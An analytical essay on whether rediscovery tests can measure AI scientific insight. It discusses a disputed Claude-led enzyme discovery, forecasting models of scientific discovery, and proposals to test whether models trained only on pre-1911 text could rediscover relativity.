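The scientists asked for "interesting new examples" of such enzymes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents searched a huge database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in phages. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's own account by Yoon, Athukoralage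 and colleagues, describes the repeats as units of about 200 DNA letters, with a partner gene nearby. During infection, the phage copies the repeats into many separate pieces of RNA. Nobody knows yet what the system does.

"Find something interesting" is much more open than Penadés's question, but people still chose the enzyme family, which already underlies several laboratory tools, and where to search. They also had a good idea of what an interesting example might look like. Yoon and colleagues explain that these enzymes often sit beside a partner protein and stretches of RNA that don't code for proteins, and that biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat. Some of the ingredients had also been published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had described the enzyme in a giant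 phage called MarsHill, along with the non-coding region beside it. Nobody had directed Claude to that phage or region, and its claimed contribution was to see that the region consists of repeats, connect it with the partner gene and propose that the three form a family of systems.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of a New York Times report, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. His group used data from the same 2022 experiment that, according to Anthropic, its agents had found for themselves. He also used Claude constantly for three years and uploaded drafts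 of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on these drafts.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

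If Mestre's dates are right, Claude did not find the system first. But if Claude found it independently, this is a multiple discovery, and Claude's part in it could show insight just as Wallace's did. A third group may also have been close. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The closeness of the groups' work suggests that the finding would probably have appeared soon, but not that it was obvious.

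If Mestre's drafts reached the model, the match is weak evidence of insight. A cut-off date would not have excluded them, because a draft shared with a chatbot has no publication date. Penadés had the same worry when he wrote to Google. As scientists put more of their unfinished work into these systems, it will become less safe to assume that a system has had no access to unpublished results.

The best evidence that Claude worked independently is the record of its search. Yoon and colleagues say that the transcripts show it reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. A model reciting a remembered result wouldn't need to look. But the evidence comes from the company whose claim is in dispute, and a model that had learned about these enzymes might be more likely to notice that they were unusual.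 An outside team could repeat the search with a model that finished training before Mestre uploaded his drafts. Success would largely settle the matter, but failure would settle much less, since an older model might be less able.

Even if Claude worked independently, it noticed something without explaining it. Scripps News quotes Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota researcher not involved in the work, as saying that the results don't demonstrate gene editing or provide "a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening". The discovery has yet to show insight in the sense of understanding, but it is a strong candidate for insight in the sense of noticing what others missed. Mestre's priority weakens that claim only slightly, because it means just one other research group had noticed the finding earlier.

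### People also get their questions from others

Defenders of rediscovery tests can reply that most researchers don't choose their own questions either. A supervisor gives a doctoral student a problem, a funding body asks for proposals on a theme, and mathematicians work through lists of problems that others drew up. Few people would say that a student who solves a problem lacks insight because the supervisor chose it. Kuhn's puzzle-solvers usually knew what they were looking for but still needed ingenuity to find it.

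Defenders can make the same argument about ingredients. Other people read Malthus, as Darwin and Wallace did, without arriving at natural selection, so defenders can argue that a system given the right papers still has work to do.

This reply is right about what solving a given problem can take, but a supervisor doesn't know whether a question has an answer. A tester takes the question from a paper that succeeded, so the system can safely treat it as having an answer that was interesting enough to publish. Many chess players can find a winning sacrifice in a puzzle, where they know from the caption that there is one, but overlook the same sacrifice in a game. They still have to find the move in the puzzle, but they don't have to decide whether to look for it. He-Yueya and colleagues' parent papers provide similar help, because the system can assume that the two are related.

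A tester could count such hints against the system, as Wen and colleagues do when they measure the bits of help that a model needs. The tester could also remove the hints by taking questions from public registries of clinical trials. Medical researchers register many trials before they know the results, so the wording of the questions couldn't reflect the outcome. Plenty of those trials find nothing, so a system couldn't infer from the question that the treatment worked.

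It is harder to give a system ingredients without implying that they are worth combining. A tester could mix pairs of papers that a later paper combined with pairs that nobody combined, and ask the system which are worth combining. A system with good judgment should pick more of the combined pairs than it would by chance. But the tester would have to count every other pair as a wrong answer, and some of those may be excellent ideas that nobody had.

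## Likely discoveries and good discoveries

Premise 1 is that the answer key holds only what the field went on to publish. Counting an unpublished idea as wrong is fair only if fields publish their good ideas promptly. Whether a field publishes a finding depends on the finding's merit (how true, useful or fruitful it is) and its availability (how likely the field's current researchers are to think of it, given what and whom they know).

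In the invented battery field, there is a 60% chance that someone will try a slightly higher dose of additive A, and a 30% chance that it works. There is a 5% chance that someone will replace the liquid with a gel, and an 80% chance that it works. If the field publishes only successes, the higher dose has an 18% chance of entering the answer key and the gel has a 4% chance. A system given all these numbers would have to rank the higher dose first to maximise its expected score, although the gel is much more likely to work.

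### Predicting the scientists

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, measured how much a forecaster gains by taking account of who the scientists are. They defined a discovery as the first report that links a known material with a known property. Their forecasting method starts from a network in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties mentioned in its title or abstract. A program then takes random walks through the network:

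1. Start at a property, such as ferroelectricity (an electric polarisation that an outside field can reverse).
2. Go to a random paper that mentions it.
3. Pick a material or an author from that paper, with equal chances of each.
4. Go to another random paper that includes the chosen material or author, pick again, and continue for up to 20 steps.

One walk might go from ferroelectricity to a paper, then to one of its authors, and then to lead titanate, which she studied in an earlier project. She might think of testing lead titanate in roughly the same way. Steps through authors stand for experience and conversation, and steps through materials stand for reading.

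For each property, Sourati and Evans took 250,000 walks using papers from the five years before a cut-off, which was the start of 2001, or the start of 2020 for COVID-19. They deleted the authors from the sequences these walks produced and ran Word2Vec, a program that assigns similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, on the rest. Their predictions were the 50 materials whose numbers were closest to the property's. For comparison, they also ran Word2Vec on the text of abstracts, as Tshitoyan and colleagues had done to rank thermoelectric materials.

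| What they predicted | What counted as a discovery | Gain in precision over the text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Materials with three energy-related properties | The first paper to mention the material together with the property | About 100% on average |
| Existing drugs for 100 diseases | A drug–disease link recorded by the curators of a toxicology database | 43% |
| Drugs and vaccines for COVID-19 | Inclusion in a registered COVID-19 trial, whatever its result | "350 to 400%" |

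The COVID-19 figure is probably a slip. After a year, 36–38% of the network's predictions had entered trials, compared with 10% of the text-only model's. That is 3.6 to 3.8 times the rate, or 260–280% higher. The abstract of an earlier version, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (Sourati and Evans, 2021), gives 260%.

Information about the scientists explains only part of these gains. Walks that skipped the authors still beat the text-only model substantially, perhaps because abstracts contain many vague words that mislead Word2Vec. Sourati and Evans made a cleaner comparison by training a neural network with and without the authors. With them, its precision was 62% for thermoelectric, 58% for ferroelectric and 74% for photovoltaic materials. Without them, it was 48%, 50% and 58%, so including the authors raised precision by 8 to 16 percentage points.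 Walks that visited only authors did much worse than the others, so the method also needs information about the materials.

The network could also predict who would make the discoveries. Sourati and Evans calculated how likely a walk was to go from a property, through one material, to each author. Of the 50 authors with the highest probabilities, 40% published a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material a year later, and 20% a new photovoltaic one. Many of them were probably already prolific in the field, which would make them easier to predict. But the result means a forecaster can predict where discoveries will come from without knowing any chemistry.

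A forecaster can therefore raise its rediscovery score by getting better at predicting either how nature behaves or what scientists will do, and two of the three answer keys barely separate these skills. In one, a material counted as a discovery once its name appeared in an abstract alongside words for the property, even if the paper found that the material lacked the property. In the other, a COVID-19 drug counted once somebody decided to test it.

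The COVID-19 predictions show how this can affect a comparison. By July 2021, the network had 21 hits among its 50 predictions and the text-only model had 6. The network's 19 exclusive hits included oxygen, calcium, iron, zinc, vitamin D and ethanol, which are all common in medical literature. The text-only model's four exclusive hits were amantadine, tenofovir alafenamide, nitazoxanide and danoprevir, most of them antiviral drugs. Oxygen appeared in the literature 90,304 times and danoprevir only 20 times. The score doesn't measure how the trials turned out, which would determine which list was more useful to a doctor.

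One of the network's hits, the hormone progesterone, shows that following researchers can also mean following their reasons. Two groups had a sensible argument for registering trials of it, since fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19 and progesterone reduces inflammation. The network's walks from coronaviruses to progesterone often passed through papers on how diseases differ between the sexes. The network also contained 75% of the papers from 2015–2019 that one trial cited.

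A system may beat a text-only extrapolator because it has learned who works on what, so the log-score correction needs a baseline that also uses author information.

### Steering away from the crowd

If availability can be predicted, a program can also avoid it. Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, tried this, and their 2023 paper reports it again alongside the forecasts. They gave every material two scores. Distance is the length of the shortest path through the network, by way of authors, from the property to the material. Plausibility is how closely the text-only model associates the two. After putting both on a common scale, they combined them with a mixing coefficient, β, which runs from −1 to 1:

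final score = β × distance + (1 − |β|) × plausibility

A negative β favours materials close to the researchers who study the property, and a positive β favours materials far from them. At 0, only plausibility counts. Here are three invented materials:

| Material | Distance | Plausibility | Score at β = −0.3 | β = 0 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, familiar and very plausible | −1 | 2 | **1.70** | **2.00** | 1.10 | −0.40 |
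| L, unfamiliar and plausible | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 | **1.35** | 1.10 |
| M, very unfamiliar and implausible | 2 | −1 | −1.30 | −1.00 | −0.10 | **1.40** |

A moderate β picks L, which researchers would probably overlook, and a large β picks M, which they would be right to overlook.

As β rose, fewer of the 50 predictions appeared in later papers. Those that did took longer on average for the energy-related properties, COVID-19 and 70% of the other diseases. No COVID-19 prediction with β above 0.4 entered a trial during the study. A rediscovery test with a short answer key would therefore have scored these settings close to zero.

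Whether the test would have been right depends on why nobody had pursued the ideas. Sourati and Evans reason that if scientists chose their problems purely on merit, the ideas they left alone would be worse, and merit would fall as ideas became less likely to be discovered. If scientists instead crowd around past successes, they may already have found the best ideas there, and the ideas they are less likely to discover could be just as good or better.

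There is some historical evidence of crowding. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) describes how fields settle on shared problems and methods, which helps researchers trust each other's results but crowds out alternatives. In early AI, programs that followed logical rules drew attention and funding away from neural networks for decades. A rediscovery test from that period would have marked many neural network proposals as misses, although such networks now dominate the field. But computers then were too weak to run large networks, so some of the neglect was reasonable.

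Duede and Evans also cite research on what happens to a field when a leading life scientist dies early. The scientist's collaborators publish less in the field, outsiders publish more, and the outsiders' papers are cited unusually often. If the scientist had lived, the answer key for those years would probably have left out some of the outsiders' ideas, even though the ideas would have been just as good.

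Sourati and Evans used calculations to estimate the merit of ideas that nobody had tested. For thermoelectric materials, they used the power factor, computed from quantum physics, which measures how much electrical power a material can yield from a temperature difference. For ferroelectric materials, they used the computed strength of the polarisation. For drugs, they measured how close a drug's target proteins lie to the disease's proteins in a map of protein interactions.

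On these measures, average merit did not collapse until β reached about 0.4, but the share of predictions that scientists later published fell sharply as β went from negative to positive. For some properties, the predictions had higher average merit than the discoveries scientists published. Sourati and Evans then estimated the chance that a prediction would be both promising and unpublished. The best β varied, but values from 0.2 to 0.3 did well most consistently.

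The results for individual diseases are less encouraging. In this table, overlap is the percentage of predictions that match known discoveries, and merit is the protein measure, where higher is better.

| Disease | Overlap at β = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Merit at β = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alopecia | 37 | 26 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Angioedema | 11 | 10 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
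| Glioblastoma | 33 | 25 | 13 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Carcinoma | 15 | 12 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Average of the first 30 diseases in alphabetical order | 16 | 14 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Steering away from researchers raised merit for alopecia (hair loss) but sharply reduced it for carcinoma. On average, overlap and merit both fell by about a third between β = 0 and β = 0.4, though the figure for merit is only a rough guide because the merit scale has no natural zero. For these diseases, steering away from researchers was clearly better than imitating them, but it is doubtful that it was better than ignoring them, as β = 0 does.

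### How far to trust the calculations

The merit scores cover 178 of the 404 properties that Sourati and Evans studied. Of 12,600 materials that papers mentioned in the five years before the cut-off, only about 3,500 have a computed power factor. For ferroelectricity, 167 compounds have scores and every other material counts as zero, including any whose score nobody has calculated.

The calculations also leave out much of what makes an idea good. A thermoelectric material needs low thermal conductivity as well as a high power factor. A drug that acts on the right proteins may make the disease worse or be too toxic to use. The protein map also depends on scientists' attention, because they have found more interactions for the proteins and drugs they have studied most.

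Sourati and Evans call the measures conservative because they rest on widely accepted theory that scientists in the field could have used themselves. That is a good reason to take a high score seriously. But it also means that the measures can identify only neglected ideas that current theory supports. An idea that contradicts the theory, or depends on something the theory leaves out, would score badly however good it was.

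No one in the study synthesised a material or gave a patient a drug, so the study shows only that some neglected ideas look promising on paper. Failing to match a later publication is therefore weak evidence that an idea is bad, but the study doesn't show that the neglected ideas were better than the published ones.

### Surprise and impact

Published papers offer another way to examine whether the predictable findings are the valuable ones. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) found that papers with unexpected combinations of topics, or of the journals they cite, are more likely to be among the most cited. The preprint, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (Shi and Evans, 2019), models which combinations researchers will publish, covering almost 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and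 6.5 million patents.

The model multiplies two quantities. Complementarity is how well the ingredients fit together, judging by earlier papers. Availability is how much researchers have been exposed to each ingredient, which the model infers from how often they have used it. In symbols, the expected number of papers with a combination h is:

λ(h) = (Σ_d Π_i θ_id) × Π_i r_i

θ_id is the probability that ingredient i belongs to theme d, and r_i is the ingredient's availability. Suppose there are two themes. Ingredient a belongs to them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, b with 0.8 and 0.2, and c with 0.1 and 0.9. The complementarity of a and b is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the complementarity of a and c is 0.18. If a and b each have an availability of 1 and c has 5, the expected number of papers is 0.74 for a with b and 0.90 for a with c. The second pair is likelier even though it fits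 less well, because c is five times as available as b.

The model forecasts very well by one standard. When it was given a real new combination and a random one, it assigned the real one the higher value 98% of the time in biomedicine, 97% in physics and 95% for patents. Random combinations are easy to reject, so this doesn't mean it could pick next year's papers from a list of sensible candidates.

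Shi and Evans measured surprise as the negative logarithm of complementarity, so less complementary pairs are more surprising. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising topics were about twice as likely as random papers to reach the top 10% by citations, and those with the most surprising mix of cited journals were about four times as likely. Papers that were extremely surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, which gives them nearly a 50% chance. Nobel prize-winning papers combined very surprising topics but cited a less surprising mix of journals than average.

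A rediscovery score that counts every hit equally is therefore easiest to raise by predicting the kind of paper least likely to have a large impact. This strengthens the objection, though two things limit how much.

Citations also measure attention. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, which used citations as a stand-in for impact, warns that they depend on the field and on social dynamics, and don't fully capture originality or practical value. Shi and Evans also could study only published papers, so their results leave out ideas that never reached publication. Suppose one in 50 surprising ideas is published and half of those become highly cited, while half of ordinary ideas are published and a tenth of those become highly cited. Then a surprising idea has a 1% chance of becoming a highly cited paper, compared with 5% for an ordinary one, and a system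 that proposed only surprising ideas would mostly waste its readers' time.

Shi and Evans also found that the strongest predictor of high citations was an "expedition", in which researchers publish for an audience far from their own field. Papers with the most unexpected audiences were 3.5 times as likely as random ones to be highly cited. An idea can be readily available to one community and almost unavailable to another, as in Swanson's fish-oil case, so a tester has to decide which community to use when measuring availability.

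### Scoring the ideas nobody was placed to have

Defenders can best answer these objections by measuring how available each finding was at the cut-off and counting separately the hits that were far from any existing researcher's work. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, did something close to this for research on language models.

The team began with 16,068 conference papers. A language model broke each paper's methods into short statements, and a clustering program grouped similar statements from different papers into 273 "idea atoms", each a recurring technique or mechanism. A typical paper contains three or four atoms. They then trained two models.

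The coherence model estimates whether a set of atoms could plausibly belong to one paper. It takes the atoms one at a time and predicts each from the ones before it. The coherence of a set S is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

C(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_t log p(a_t | the earlier atoms)

The availability model estimates whether any group of researchers is in a position to propose the set. It was trained to match some of an author's atoms with the rest of that author's atoms, from among those of many authors. It can compare any new set with the past work of 39,791 authors. The availability A(S) is the median similarity between the set and the authors closest to it, so one very versatile researcher can't make an odd combination look available. Unavailability U(S) is −A(S).

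The team ranks sets with the formula

F_β(S) = (1 − β) z_C(S) + β z_U(S)

where z_C and z_U are C and U on a common scale and β runs from 0 to 1. For positive β, this is Sourati and Evans's formula with different ingredients. Network distance would not have worked here, because researchers in machine learning publish so widely that almost any two atoms are within two steps of each other.

For the test that matters most to premise 1, the team rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025. That left 191 atoms, which form 1,143,135 possible sets of three. The team compared the 10,000 top-ranked sets with the 2,424 that appeared in 2025 papers. Of the sets in 2025 papers, 1,411 were "strictly novel", meaning that no earlier paper in the collection contained all three atoms. Choosing 10,000 sets at random would have produced about 21 hits, 12 of them strictly novel.

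| β | All hits | Compared with chance | Strictly novel hits | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 35.9 times | 29 | 2.35 times |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4 times | 40 | 3.24 times |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 times | 16 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The 35.9 is much less impressive than it looks, because 733 of the 762 hits at β = 0 were combinations that had already appeared in earlier papers. The method found 72% of the 2025 combinations that repeated old ones but only 2% of the strictly novel ones. This strongly supports the criticism that a method can raise its score by repeating what the field already does.

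The 3.24 figure supports the defenders. Steering away from existing researchers cut the total number of hits by 40% but increased the number of strictly novel ones, so a tester who counts these separately can reward a system for doing so. One of the 2025 papers, *Judge Decoding*, describes a faster way for a large language model to check text drafted by a smaller one. Its atoms ranked 1,489th on coherence alone and first of 1.14 million when β was between 0.5 and 0.6. A reviewer had called the approach novel, and the conference selected the paper for an oral presentation.

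But the evidence for the reply is thin. The gain from 29 to 40 hits could be partly luck, especially since β = 0.4 was one of eleven settings the team tried. A hit also requires only the same three atoms, which two quite different ideas could share. The availability model is imprecise too. In a test on researchers who were new in 2025, it scored a combination from a researcher's own work above someone else's about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the sets it labels unavailable were probably well within somebody's reach.

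Coherence is also distinct from merit, because it measures resemblance to earlier papers. Shi and Evans's complementarity measures much the same thing, and in their data the papers that least resembled earlier ones were the most likely to be highly cited. A search for coherent but unavailable ideas could therefore miss discoveries whose ingredients had never seemed to belong together.

The two standards also lead to different choices of β. Artiles and colleagues used 0.7 to generate new ideas because it gave the best balance of originality and coherence. The rediscovery score is highest at 0, where the ideas stay closest to what the field already does.

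They therefore also assessed the ideas without reference to later papers. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the method's ideas an average of 4.03, the same as ideas from Claude Opus 4.7. Random combinations of atoms got 3.75, so a language model can apparently make almost any combination sound reasonable. AI agents then ran small experiments on ten ideas from each method, and a GPT-5.5 judge compared the reports. On average, the method's ideas ranked above Claude's and far above the random ones. This is some evidence that the ideas have merit, whether or not anyone has published them, but the sample was small, and two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

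Later papers can't show whether unpublished combinations were bad ideas, and the same is true of the unmatched ideas in Jiang's test. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit failed attempts, and add that researchers may also avoid an idea for ethical or safety reasons. In the invented battery field, the gel could be missing from the literature because nobody considered it, or because three laboratories found that it cracks.

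## Rediscovering a conceptual leap

Most answer keys hold whatever a field published next, so they contain mostly ordinary steps. A tester can instead use one finding that changed how scientists thought, such as Einstein's theory of relativity. Nobody could have reached relativity by repeating the previous year's papers, so premise 3 looks much weaker for this kind of test. But a hit is evidence of insight only if the system has never read the answer, and it meets the critics' standard only if the finding was far from earlier work.

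### Two versions of the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has long wanted AI systems to invent hypotheses as well as prove them. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asks whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it arrives by itself at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he offered this as an indicator of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

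Five academics published a fuller protocol in May 2026, which would work for any past breakthrough:

1. The developers give a testing team the system's architecture, specification and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a breakthrough that the system hasn't seen and collects everything people knew before it. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but must have no other source of knowledge.
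3. The testers direct the system to the problems that scientists of the time had not solved.
4. Experts act as its research assistants. If it asks for experimental results, they supply any that scientists had or could have obtained at the time. If the experiment was impossible then, the system can design another, and the experts have to get it done.
5. The run ends when the system says it has finished, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. The experts then compare its answer with the real breakthrough.

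The five worry that step 3 could introduce a "guiding hand", for instance by drawing attention to facts that only hindsight shows to be crucial. Their own example runs this risk. For special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, they would ask the system to explain time dilation or the behaviour of light. Asking about time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, gives away part of the answer because it is one of the theory's main conclusions. Asking about the behaviour of light is fairer, because physicists before 1905 already knew that experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled.

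Hassabis's version has the same problem. In 1911 very few physicists thought that Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing, so a tester who asks for a new one has supplied a question that few of them were asking. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) consider posing the right question the critical skill that AI for physics still lacks.

### Models trained only on old text

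Either version of the test needs a system that has never read about relativity. Telling a modern model to act as if the year were 1911 isn't enough, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*).

Another approach is to disguise landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do in *AInstein*. Relativity is a bad candidate for this, as an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows. A 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model had to say which of two rival accounts of the same facts was a reinterpretation. Over five cases, it was right 87% of the time with the real names visible, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when every name was changed. The exception was Einstein's theory against that of Hendrik Lorentz, the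 Dutch physicist who kept the ether. The model got this one right every time because it could recognise the formula whatever the symbols were called.

The remaining option is to train a new model on old text. Michael Hla has made two series of such models, each with 3.29 billion parameters. He describes the later one in *GPT-1905*, posted under the username mhla. He trained it on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books and newspapers published before 1905. Hla says it has learned about Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not about special relativity.

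His other series stops at 1900. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, he explains that the standard version had taken in some later text, so he started again with stricter data. The new model learned first from general text and then from physics texts, all from before 1900. The next two stages are instruction training and what he calls "discovery RL" (reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward). In a test of rediscovery, the rewards need as much scrutiny as the text, because if answers earn more for resembling modern physics, the model gradually learns modern physics without reading anything written after 1900. Hla's two descriptions explain how he built the models but give no results on relativity.

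Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, is the largest of these models whose makers have published detailed tests. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They mention Hassabis's question, but Talkie can't be used to answer it, since general relativity was already fifteen years old at the cut-off. They suggest later targets, including the helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and the 1942 patent for photocopying, but haven't reported trying any of them.

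They did run three other tests. In one, they measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to Talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In another, they showed their models a few programs in Python, a language invented decades after the cut-off, and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to an example. The best solution decoded a cipher. The model had been shown the encoding program, which shifts each letter forward by five places, and it changed the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, though inventing the computer would take much more.

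The third test compared Talkie with a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on recent web pages. The twin did better on average, but leaving out questions about things nobody knew in 1930 removed about half of its lead on knowledge tests.

### What a small model's failure shows

If one of these models failed to find relativity, the most likely reason would be that it is bad at science in general. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built their own model, TypewriterLM, and compared several models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

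| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder questions. The conversational versions of these models also know little about the period before their cut-offs. When Luo and colleagues asked them to date and explain events from that period, GPT-1900 scored 5.6%, TypewriterLM 6.2% and Talkie 34.5%. A person who knew this little would also fail to discover relativity, so the models' failure is weak evidence about whether better-informed models could.

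A small model's failure would be more informative if the tester also ran a modern twin, a model of the same design trained on text that covers relativity. If the twin can't solve problems in relativity, the design is too small to handle the theory, and the old model's failure isn't evidence about its ability to make conceptual leaps. If the twin can solve them, a model that size can at least handle the theory, and the old model's failure needs another explanation.

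Testing a series of models of increasing size would be better still. If larger models rediscovered more of the modest findings made just after their cut-offs, a small model's failure on relativity would be weak evidence of what a large one might do. If performance on school science improved with size but discovery didn't, that would suggest that something other than size is missing.

It may not be possible to extend the series far enough. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Much less text exists from before 1911. Old text is also harder to learn from, because computers have to transcribe it from scanned pages. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple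 automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. These models are also trained mainly on English text, whereas Einstein drew on much work in German and French.

A success would be much more informative than a failure, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data. Talkie can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so its filter let later text through. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogues that list a journal under the year it began, which lets later volumes get past a date filter. A physics journal founded in 1890 could bring in general relativity the same way.

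### Whether language models can make the leap

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that current kinds of language models could not have invented general relativity, however capable they became at their usual tasks. If he is right, we could generalise from a small model's failure to larger models. Zahavy is a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose chief, Hassabis, proposed the test.

He starts with three kinds of inference taken from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which the invented batteries can illustrate. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If acid destroys electrodes and this battery contains acid, its electrodes will fail. Induction finds a rule from many cases. If every battery with acid in it has failed, we might conclude that acid destroys electrodes. Abduction guesses a cause for something surprising. If these electrodes have failed and acid would explain it, perhaps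 the battery contains acid. The guess can also be a new rule. Unlike deduction, abduction can reach a false conclusion from true premises.

Zahavy's first premise is that induction couldn't have produced general relativity, because there was too little data to justify a new theory. Experiments had confirmed Newton's assumption that an object's resistance to being pushed matches its response to gravity, to about one part in a billion. The one known discrepancy was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that only looked for the simplest fit to the data might well have proposed a planet too.

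Newton's gravity also had a theoretical problem. It acts instantly over any distance, which conflicted with the newer theories of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy acknowledges that this conflict motivated Einstein and that an AI searching the literature for contradictions could plausibly find it. His premise therefore holds for a system that learns from planetary measurements, but a language model learns from physicists' arguments, which discuss this conflict.

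The second premise is that deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, since it only derives what follows from its starting assumptions. Zahavy allows that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, but he thinks the hard part is finding those assumptions.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an objection that Zheng-Xin raised in a public reply to Zahavy. Richard Feynman later reached the equations of general relativity by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory, so Einstein's leap is not the only way to get there. It may still have been the only way in 1911, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet and Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for.

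The third premise, reached by elimination, is that the theory came from abduction. Zahavy adds that Einstein did this by imagining physical sensations. Einstein pictured a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rises to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that the effects of acceleration and gravity are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

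The argument is weakest where it relies on an imagined sensation. Balani and Panda's counterexample is Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts. Planck was working on a formal problem in the theory of heat radiation, and no bodily experience suggested the answer. Balani and Panda also describe Farmer's argument that people can make an abduction just by recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. Einstein's principle might be an example, since it unifies two kinds of mass that Newton's theory treats as separate but equal.

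Balani and Panda go too far in saying that Planck had no data to work from. Shalyt and colleagues group his early radiation formula with Kepler's laws, as equations that fitted measurements before anyone could explain them. Planck's case therefore weakens the claim about bodies more than it supports the claim that induction played no part.

The last premise is that language models can't make such a jump because they handle words without experience of what the words describe. Zahavy proposes training AI in simulated worlds where it can act, for example by cutting the cable of an imagined lift. He reports no experiment testing whether language models fail without such training.

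Zahavy gives the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test in which a solver works out a hidden rule from a few coloured grids, as an example of problems that require an abductive leap. Leading models now solve most of the puzzles in the first version of the test, so they can make some abductive leaps. His claim therefore has to rest on the other part of Einstein's method, inventing the situation that needed explaining.

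Balani and Panda reach the same conclusion as he does, but for a different reason. They argue that theorists abandon a rule when keeping it has unacceptable consequences, as when classical theory implied that a warm object gives off infinite energy, whereas being wrong has no consequences for a language model with fixed weights. Their evidence is that as tasks got harder, models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% while the randomness of their answers barely changed. That is a good reason to distrust the models' confidence, but it doesn't show that they can't question an assumption.

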